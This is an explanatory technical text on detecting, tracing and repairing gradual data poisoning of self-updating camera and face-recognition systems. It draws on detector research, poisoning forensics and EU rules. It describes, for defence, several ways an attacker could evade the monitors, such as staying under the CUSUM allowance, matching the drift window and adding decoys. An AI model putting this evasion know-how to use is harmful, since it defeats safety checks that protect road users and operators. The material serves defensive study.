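The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of detector against a patient attacker. If she halves her pace, the gap to the moving baseline stays at 0.2, which is below the allowance, so she can continue indefinitely.

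Noise reduces CUSUM's advantage over the single-day limit, which without noise is an alarm on day 35 rather than day 150. On a day when the score is already high, the shift can push it over the three-deviation limit, and with normally distributed noise this would probably happen by about day 60. CUSUM with h = 5 would also give a false alarm about every 140 days, compared with every 740 for the single-day limit. Raising h to 8 makes the false-alarm rates roughly equal and delays CUSUM's noise-free alarm only to day 41. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold to match a desired false-alarm rate.

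An attacker who keeps the total shift below k usually escapes detection, because the sum then has no tendency to grow. The choice of k therefore sets how much damage the operator tolerates. Shifts below k can still cause alarms by chance, about every 120 days for a lasting shift of 0.2 with h = 8. Before choosing k, the operator should find out how far the score moves before the system misreads the sign. If that happens at a shift of 0.2, a k of 0.25 is too large.

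In research on industrial sensors, a standard measure of what such a detector permits is the damage from a zero-alarm attack, in which the attacker always keeps the test statistic at or below the threshold. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses this damage as a benchmark. Against the CUSUM above, again ignoring noise, the attacker could shift the score by 5.25 on one day and by 0.25 on every day after that. A single-day limit would catch the first step, so both checks are worth running. These studies assume an attacker who can read and alter the sensor data. Someone with a lamp doesn't see S and would have to stay further below the threshold.

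### Checking which way the updates push

Natural changes in a face or a scene tend to scatter, while an attacker has to keep pushing towards her target. Lovisotto's team built a detector on this difference. If c is the centre of the owner's template and x_i is a newly added feature vector, the direction of the update is Δ_i = c − x_i, and the detector computes

cos θ = (Δ_i · Δ_{i+1}) / ( ‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_{i+1}‖ )

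for each pair of consecutive updates. Two updates in the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) give 0.98, while (1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 1) give −0.10. The system raises an alarm when the value is too high.

Some natural changes in appearance also produce updates in one direction. For example, pictures of the same person with a beard lie close together in feature space. The team therefore tested the detector on 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the share of attack pairs the detector misses equals the share of natural pairs it wrongly flags.

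| Natural variation | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The paper summarises these rates as 7–14 per cent. Glasses were the hardest case, perhaps because the training data contained few sunglasses and the networks had not learned to ignore them. The detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks at the second injected image, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent figure counts whole attacks rather than pairs, and the first pair of an attack was probably easier to recognise than later ones.

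An error rate of 7 per cent is high for a phone that updates its template every day. It would mean about two false alarms a month, each of which could block a legitimate update. The experiment also used natural images in random order. In real use, consecutive pictures may share the same room and light, which could make natural updates look more alike and raise the number of false alarms.

They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Because it compares only consecutive updates, she could alternate her attack images with images that push in other directions. The owner might even do this for her by unlocking the phone between her attempts. A defender could respond by looking at many updates together. If each of n updates is scaled to length 1, giving u_i, the ratio

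R = ‖ u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n ‖ / n

is 1 when they all point the same way and about 1/√n when they scatter at random. For 100 updates, R is about 0.10 with no attack, 0.31 if 30 per cent of the updates push towards one target, and 0.11 if 5 per cent do. This would expose a large attacker's share however she orders the images, but not a small one.

Attackers make less progress when they have to evade detection. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a randomness test to an ordinary threshold on sensor errors. To do the most damage while passing both tests, an attacker pushes the error to the threshold as often as the randomness test allows and keeps the remaining errors small and opposite in sign.

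### Comparing old and new data

An operator without true labels can compare the distribution of recent images, features or predicted labels with that of an earlier period. The result depends on which periods the detector compares. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) works out exactly which changes common detection schemes miss, assuming unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference.

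| Compared with the most recent window of length l | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| The window of length l just before it | Any pattern that repeats every l |
| A fixed window at the start | A pattern that repeats every l and has the same average as the starting window |
| All data so far | A change within the starting period, if the data afterwards stays constant at that period's average |

Suppose an attacker shines a lamp on the 30 sign every Saturday, and the detector compares each week with the week before. The detector has its best chance in the first week of the attack, when only the newer week includes a Saturday under the lamp. After two weeks, both windows include one and look the same. A fixed window recorded before the attack would keep showing the difference. But if the attack was already under way when the operator recorded that window, the comparison would treat the lamp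 as normal.

In simulations with 500 runs per setting, the detectors missed almost exactly the patterns the theory predicted they would miss. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples missed one repeating pattern that a detector with a 150-sample window caught. Running detectors with different windows is therefore useful, because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

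But the window length that hides an attack may be the one an operator would naturally choose. To find a leak in a water network, Hinder and colleagues used a one-week window so that weekend changes in demand would not trigger the detector. With a one-day window, it mostly detected those changes. Someone monitoring traffic cameras has the same reason to choose a week, so they should add a second detector with a different window.

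Tests that compare one feature at a time miss changes in how features occur together. If the model starts to label one 30 sign as 80, the overall share of 80 labels hardly changes, but the label 80 is new at that site. Comparing labels separately for each site would reveal the change.

### Sequential tests with controlled false alarms

A change in the data may be harmless, so an operator mainly wants to know whether the system makes more errors. But if the operator tests for this every day, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 99.4 per cent.

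Podkopaev and Ramdas solved it in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) with confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The test calculates an upper bound U on the model's original error rate and a lower bound L_t on its average error rate in use up to time t. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator tolerates. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however long the test runs. But the test needs correct labels for images taken in use, so someone has to check at least a random sample of them.

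Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, removed that requirement and allowed the model to change while the test runs. They use the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability, as a substitute for the labels. Under an assumption about how well uncertainty tracks errors,

average error in use ≥ τ · ( q_use − q_ref )

Here q_use is the share of images in use that the model is uncertain about, and q_ref is the share of labelled reference images that it is uncertain about but gets right. For right-or-wrong errors, the constant τ can be close to 1. In that case, if q_use is 30 per cent and q_ref is 8 per cent, the error rate is at least about 22 per cent.

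The experiments used 1,000 labelled reference images, allowed the error to rise by up to 5 percentage points and limited the chance of a false alarm to 20 per cent. When strong noise degraded the images, the test raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tried. It raised no alarm on clean images, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed during adaptation and put every image in the same class. The test has to reset its uncertainty threshold on the reference images each time the model changes, because some adaptation methods make a model more confident over time.

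The test is vulnerable to slow corruption because it relies on the model's uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues studied natural shifts and collapsing models, but not attacks. A lamp that makes the model confidently answer 80 adds errors without adding uncertainty. The formula would still be correct, but the bound would stay low and the alarm would not sound. An attacker could also break the assumption in the other direction, by producing many images that the model labels correctly but with high uncertainty. That would cause false alarms until the operator stopped trusting the test.

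Both tests average the error since monitoring began, so a late rise in errors changes the result slowly. If a system runs for 300 days with 2 per cent errors and then jumps to 20 per cent, the average takes about another 115 days to pass 7 per cent, and allowing for statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. Errors at a single sign may never change a fleet's average noticeably. An operator can run a separate test for each important site and restart it with each new version, but then has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among these tests. Schirmer's team acknowledges that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

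### When the system fails before the alarm

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a preprint from March, examined whether detectors react in time. The experiments used four simulated walking robots, each with a model that predicts its next sensor readings. Hong added a gradually increasing error to the velocity readings and recorded when the prediction error set off an alarm.

In every case, the detectors almost always missed drift below a certain speed and almost always caught faster drift. A larger prediction model did not lower this threshold speed. Moderate drift made one fragile robot, Hopper, fall after 25 steps on average, before the detector had the 50 or so steps of data it needed. Hopper also fell in about half the trials with almost no drift, so it is an extreme case.

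Hong also reports that no detector flagged an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. The wave's small size weakens this evidence. At a setting of 0.01, the wave never exceeded 0.01, while the growing error reached 7 by the end of a trial.

CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95 per cent of cases without drift when applied to these prediction errors, because a walking robot's errors vary too much over time. A score from a fixed reference set should be steadier, since the images stay the same, but retraining can still change it for harmless reasons. An operator should therefore measure how much the score varies between versions trained on trusted data before choosing k and h.

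Hong says it is unknown whether the findings carry over to vision. The specific thresholds and step counts almost certainly don't. But a camera system that adapts while in use has the same timing problem, because a harmful update can take effect before any detector has enough data. The problem is easier to avoid in a fleet that retrains once a month, since the developer can test each new version on the reference set before any car receives it.

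### Telling hostile from natural drift

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) argues that ordinary drift detectors can't tell natural drift from injected data. It distinguishes attacks that insert scattered false samples from those that insert a whole group of samples consistent with each other. Scattered samples can look like noise, and filters may remove some of them. A consistent group, such as repeated images of one sign under one lamp, looks like a real change in the world, and can make a system adapt when it shouldn't or keep it from adapting when it should.

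Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend of its reconstruction errors changes. It limits the influence of extreme samples on its own training, so that a hostile minority can't easily retrain the detector as well. They tested it on 12 data streams, none of them from cameras, with 5 to 25 per cent of labels flipped or with 10 to 100 false groups of 250 samples each. It ranked ahead of five standard detectors on every stream. (The size of its lead is hard to judge, because the paper's formula measures performance lost, yet the paper treats higher values as better.)

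The approach assumes that hostile samples make up a small share of the data, while a natural change makes up a growing share. That may be true across a whole fleet but not at a single sign on a quiet road, where comparing the sign with others nearby may be more useful. Winter affects all the signs in a region, so if one sign's score changes while its neighbours' scores don't, the cause is probably local, though it could be dirt or a new street lamp rather than an attack.

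Recent results from other fields also suggest that an alarm does not prove an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of network traffic from connected devices, found that a standard detector raised many drift alarms, but few coincided with poisoning.

Attackers can also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers malware that must fool a classifier and also stay out of the 500 or so most unusual files, which a human inspects. Some attacks that work on the classifier work less well on the drift detector, so the additional check has some value. But the system also adds the most unusual files to its training data. A camera fleet that selects training images in the same way could increase the attacker's share of the training data, because it would select images such as a sign under a strange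 light.

The following table compares the methods. All of them need some data that the attacker has not touched.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Trusted data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on single days, moving baseline | Sudden changes | Slow shifts of any total size | A clean recent period |
| Fixed reference set, by class and site | Learned errors on the objects and conditions in the set | Other objects and unknown triggers | Checked, labelled images of each important site |
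| CUSUM with a fixed baseline | Small shifts that last | Most shifts that stay below k | A clean period long enough to measure normal variation |
| Direction of updates | A series of updates that push one way | A small attacker's share, or attack images mixed with others | A clean starting template and examples of natural updates |
| Comparison of distributions | Changes in images or predicted labels | Patterns that repeat with the window, and single sites hidden in a total | Unlabelled data from a clean period |
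| Sequential test with labels | A rise in the average error rate | Errors too few or too recent to move the average | A labelled starting set and checked labels for a sample of new images |
| Sequential test without labels | Errors that make the model uncertain | Confident errors | About 1,000 labelled images in the published tests |
| Drift detector hardened against poisoning | Natural drift, despite a hostile minority | An attacker who supplies most of the data at one site | A mostly clean stream with at least some correct labels |

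## Limiting updates, finding the cause and restoring the system

Slow corruption takes time to detect, and the system keeps learning in the meantime. A developer can limit the damage by restricting how quickly new images change the model, but this also delays the model's response to real changes, such as a new speed limit.

### Rules that apply before any alarm

The first rule is to cap how much one site, device or period can count. In the example of the 30 sign, the attacker supplied 1,000 of the 1,667 images in a month. Suppose she owns one of the fleet's cars and drove it past the lit sign repeatedly on five nights. If the developer gives each date the same total weight, her share falls from 60 per cent to at most 5/30, or 17 per cent. For a running average, that lowers the limit on displacement from 1.5 to 0.2. A cap per car lowers her share further, because other cars' daytime images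 from those five dates then count for more. A cap per site limits how much this sign can affect the labels of other signs, but it doesn't change her share at the sign itself.

An attacker can get around the cap on dates by coming every night. If day and night count equally, this gives her half the weight, and the limit is 1. The limit may not hold for deep networks, so caps make an attack on them slower or more laborious but don't guarantee safety.

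Caps also slow the response to real changes. If workers replace the 30 sign with a 50 sign, and the system gives equal weight to each of the last 30 dates, it takes 16 days for the new sign to gain a majority, even if 1,000 cars photograph it on the first day.

A developer can also hold new images for a while before using them, though this only delays the damage unless someone reviews the images or compares them with later ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres, recommends a similar approach for data collected from websites that anyone can edit. It says collectors should freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, or take their copies in random order, so that an attacker has to control the data for longer. With a 30-day hold, a developer could compare each held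 image with later images of the same sign. If the lamp shone for only a week, the model's labels would have changed back by then, and the odd week would stand out.

The drawback is a 30-day delay. A temporary speed limit at two-week roadworks would end before the model learned it, so the system would need another source for such limits, such as a map that doesn't contribute to the training data.

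A changed label should also need confirmation from a source that the same lamp can't mislead, such as the road authority's records or a person. For data from the web, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. Agreement among ten cars of the same type is weaker evidence than agreement among ten websites, because one lamp can mislead all the cars, while the websites may have separate owners whom an attacker has to deceive one by one. A person who looks at the stored image will probably still read 30, and the correctly labeled image would then help train the next model to resist the lamp. But people are slow and expensive, and official records can be out of date, so the developer may want to require confirmation only when the label of a known sign changes.

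Finally, the developer should keep old versions of the model and a record of the images used to train each one. The record should list each image's weight, label, site, camera and time, and whether a person or an earlier version of the model supplied the label. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add entries to but not remove them from. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and a training run stops if the database fails its certificate check.

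Signatures can't reveal this attack, because the lamp altered the scene before the camera took the picture. They show only that nobody altered the file after the camera or the developer signed it, so a signed image of the lit sign is still authentic. The record won't prevent the attack, but it makes repair much easier. Keeping it takes storage and may conflict with a duty to delete pictures of people. The agencies also call for a new validation whenever new data enters the model, which adds the time of a full test to every update.

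### Comparing old and new models on old and new images

After an alarm, an engineer has to find out whether the fault is in the model or in the images it receives. She can run old and new images through both an old and a new version of the model. The old images must date from before the change, and a person has to check the labels of the new ones.

The following error rates are invented. Each is based on 200 images of one sign, all from separate passes.

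| Case | Old model, old images | New model, old images | Old model, new images | New model, new images | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3% | 41% | Model |
| B | 2% | 3% | 38% | 39% | Scene or camera |
| C | 2% | 25% | 30% | 70% | Both |
| D | 2% | 2% | 3% | 60% | Model, but only in the new conditions |

In case A, only the new model misreads the old images, so the model has changed. In case B, both versions misread the new images, so the scene or the camera has changed.

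Case C is what slow corruption might look like while the lamp is still on. The change in the model alone adds 23 percentage points to the original 2 per cent, and the change in the images alone adds 28. Together that would make 53 per cent, but the new model misreads 70 per cent of the new images. The difference is

70 − 25 − 30 + 2 = 17 points

and it suggests that retraining has made the model more sensitive to the lamp. With 200 images in each group, this figure has a standard error of about 6 points if the four counts are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 images the standard error would be about 11 points, and the 17 would mean little.

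An engineer who finds only one of the two causes will leave much of the error in place. Removing the lamp but keeping the new model leaves 25 per cent, and restoring the old model with the lamp still there leaves 30 per cent.

Case D could be a backdoor triggered by the lamp. It could also have an innocent cause. For example, the model may no longer recognize signs in snow, and the new images may happen to show snow.

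The comparison works only if the old version predates the damage. If both versions misread the old images, say 35 and 40 per cent of them, the old version is probably corrupt too, or someone labelled the images wrongly. The engineer should then go back to an even earlier version. She should also check whether the camera's own software has changed, because new image processing can produce the same result as case B without any change to the sign or the lens.

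### Separating the scene from the camera

For case B, the engineer needs a test card with a known pattern and colours, and a second camera of the same model. She photographs the card with both cameras in the workshop, in the same light. If only the suspect camera distorts it, the fault is in that camera. If both pictures are correct and both cameras misread the sign at the roadside, the fault is in the scene.

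Holding the card in front of the sign can then narrow down the cause. If the card's colours shift there but not a metre to the side, something is shining on the sign. If they stay correct, someone may have altered the sign's surface, or a light aimed at the sign may have been off during the test. The workshop test should include the lamp check for scratches described earlier.

Using a different model as the second camera can mislead the engineer. If the second camera has an infrared filter and the first doesn't, the second will correctly read a sign lit by an infrared lamp while the first misreads it, and she might conclude that the first camera's lens is damaged. The filtered camera is useful as a third camera, however. If two cameras without the filter misread the sign and the one with the filter reads it correctly, the cause is probably infrared light.

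Cameras also go wrong through ordinary use. According to Vision Systems Design's *Beyond Model Accuracy*, vibration can gradually move a camera out of position, and vehicle maintenance can shift it slightly. The vehicle may then brake for no reason, and engineers often look for the cause in the software first. Engineers commonly check the reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where a known point should appear in the picture and where it does.

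In the hypothetical stereo camera described earlier, turning one lens sideways by only 0.1 degrees shifts its image by about 1.2 pixels. An object 12 m away then appears to be about 10 or 14.5 m away, depending on the direction of the turn. Stripes on the object could cause an error of the same size. But a turned lens also shifts the image of the test card at every site, whereas the stripes affect only the striped object.

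Some vehicles check their calibration against road signs and lane markings while driving. If they also correct it based on these checks, the correction is another update loop, which is a good reason to use a card rather than street objects for the diagnosis.

### Evidence of intent

These tests can show where a fault lies, but not whether anyone intended it. Even a scratch with an unusually large effect is weak evidence of an attack. If one accidental scratch in 200 shifts distance estimates as much as the one under investigation, a fleet with 10,000 scratched covers would have about 50 such scratches without any attacker.

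Better evidence would be something that an attack needs and an accident seldom produces. A lamp with a patterned film beside the road would be strong evidence, as would the same pattern on several signs far apart, or interference that returns shortly before each retraining. An engineer can also compare the pattern with random patterns of the same size and brightness, using the version of the model in use at the time. If the pattern misleads the model far more often than almost all the random ones, someone probably computed it. If it doesn't, an attack is still possible, because plain light is sometimes enough to mislead the model.

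The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether drift or an attack caused it. The NSA and its partners advise that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This may be reasonable for attackers who want quick results, but slow corruption is gradual by design. An operator who followed the advice could mistake it for drift and apply the agencies' usual remedy, which includes regular retraining on the latest data. Retraining on data that the attacker has tampered with would corrupt the system further.

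### Stopping and going back

To repair the system, the operator should first stop every update loop, including any adaptation in the vehicles and updates to any shared map. Before restoring an older version, the operator should copy the current model, images and logs, because the restoration could overwrite this evidence.

The operator then has to choose which version to restore. The next table gives invented error rates for monthly versions tested on unlit images of the sign. In this example, the alarm occurs in July.

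| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 40% |

Restoring the June version, the last before the alarm, would keep an error rate of 28 per cent. The February version may already have learned from the first lit images even though it looks clean, because a learned error can take many rounds of training to appear, as it did in Carlini's experiment. The operator should therefore restore a version from before the first suspect image entered the training data, a date that can be found in the version record. If the image entered in February, the operator should restore the January version.

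Going back to the January version repairs the model but not the stored data. If the developer retrains that version on the same images and labels, the error will probably return. Every pseudo-label from February onwards is suspect, including labels for other signs, because a corrupted model may have produced it. The January version can relabel ordinary images, but a person has to label those lit by the lamp, because the lamp misleads that version too.

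A rollback also removes everything useful that the model has learned since January. Until retraining is complete, the vehicle may need to get speed limits from another source or stop offering the function.

### Tracing the images responsible

If the record doesn't identify the harmful images, the developer can trace them from an error they caused. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one image x_a and the wrong label y_a that the model gives it. Their method then narrows down the training data:

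1. For each training image, a program calculates how the model's final layer would change if training made the model forget that image. To forget an image here means to give every label the same probability.
2. It divides the images into two groups according to these changes.
3. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one group while keeping its answers on all the other images.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original, the program treats the forgotten group as innocent and removes it from the list of suspects. It then divides the remaining images again.

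The condition in the last step is

ℓ(F(x_a), y_a) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a)

where F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the wrong label. For one simple attack, the average loss was 0.09 in the original model. It fell to 0.02 when the copy forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the harmful one. Those losses correspond to probabilities of about 91, 98 and 0.1 per cent.

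Shan and colleagues tested their method on nine combinations of attack and training data. On average, at least 98.4 per cent of the samples it flagged were harmful, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the harmful ones. The test closest to physical interference used 762 photographs of faces, with real glasses as the trigger. In that test, the figures were 99.5 and 97.1 per cent, and tracing took about two minutes. Two older defences, adapted for the same task, did far worse on these photographs. Only 43 per cent of the images flagged by one were harmful, and the other found none of the harmful images. Tracing through a collection of 2.6 million faces took about three and a half hours on one graphics card.

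In the test with glasses, the 3 per cent of harmful images that were missed contributed little to the attack. Removing only those images lowered its success by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for an equal number of harmful images chosen at random. Missing a larger share can leave an attack working. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which presents another tracing method, cites a finding that retraining after removing a random half of the manipulated data failed to remove even fairly simple attacks.

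An attacker who knows about the tracing can add decoy images, but in the experiments these also weakened the attack. With 10,000 decoys in a large face collection, precision (the share of blamed images that were actually harmful) fell from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell from almost 100 per cent to 21 per cent. This result doesn't match the paper's overview, which gives the worst loss of accuracy as less than 4 per cent.

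The method's first round can also help distinguish a learned error from a one-off attack. If forgetting either group disrupts the error, Shan's team concludes that poisoned data didn't cause it. Their tool was right about every digital evasion attack and ordinary mistake they tried. With the lit sign, however, both causes may be present in the same image, because the lamp would mislead even a clean model. The engineer should therefore start tracing from an unlit image that the new model misreads and the old one reads correctly.

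Road data may be harder to trace than these collections. A fleet has many images of common signs and few of any particular one. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that *Poison Forensics* performed less well on unbalanced training data, even when all of it was in one place. They also developed a tracing method for shared models that many devices help to train. The server stores the model and the devices' updates at intervals, and later uses them to identify which devices contributed to an error.

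Tracing doesn't identify the culprit either, because the images it finds may come from an honest driver who passed the sign while the lamp was on. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design an error so that tracing leads to an innocent supplier. They say nobody should assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from and confirmation by a person.

### Retraining and testing again

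After removing or relabelling the suspect images, the developer can retrain from the clean version. As a control, she should train a second model from the same starting point, keeping the suspect images with their wrong labels and removing an equal number of randomly chosen images. If the error disappears only in the first model, the suspect images probably caused it. If it disappears in both, something else about the retraining removed it.

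The repaired model must then pass tests on the fixed reference set, with results for each class and site, and on new drives past the sign with the lamp off. Meeting the 5 per cent bound given earlier takes 59 drives without an error. The model must also be tested with the lamp on, because removing lit images from the training data doesn't make it resist the lamp. The developer can then release the model to a few vehicles and restart the updates with the caps and holding periods in place.

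### What official texts ask for

The joint guidance on AI data is a set of best practices, not a law. NIST, the US standards institute, also describes its attack taxonomy, written by Vassilev and colleagues, as voluntary guidance. Buyers and suppliers can use the taxonomy's common terms to specify tests, but following it doesn't certify a camera as safe.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers systems that continue to learn in use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address such feedback loops with appropriate measures. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond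 to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or use inputs designed to cause a mistake.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a natural cause of changes in the data, separately from attacks. An attacker with a lamp would exploit a feedback loop to poison the training data, so both paragraphs could apply. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it once a month and installs the new version. Article 15 sets no caps, holding periods or permitted error rates, so developers have to justify their own.

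These duties don't apply yet. Amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
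| Safety components of products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some cameras in these fields aren't high-risk. The Act's list excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, so it doesn't cover the face check that unlocks a phone. The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes those that serve only convenience or efficiency. A camera that holds a traffic light on red while someone crosses would probably qualify, but one that only counts cars to improve traffic flow probably wouldn't.

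Article 15 doesn't directly cover cars, because the AI Act leaves the requirements for AI in road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The 2026 amendments treat machinery similarly. White & Case name machinery as an example for the 2028 date, but later in their article they say the amendments removed it from the full high-risk rules. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, also reports the move to separate rules. Under Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery regulation through further legislation. A manufacturer of camera-guided robots will therefore have to look in the machinery regulation, rather than the AI Act, for its duties on poisoning and feedback loops.
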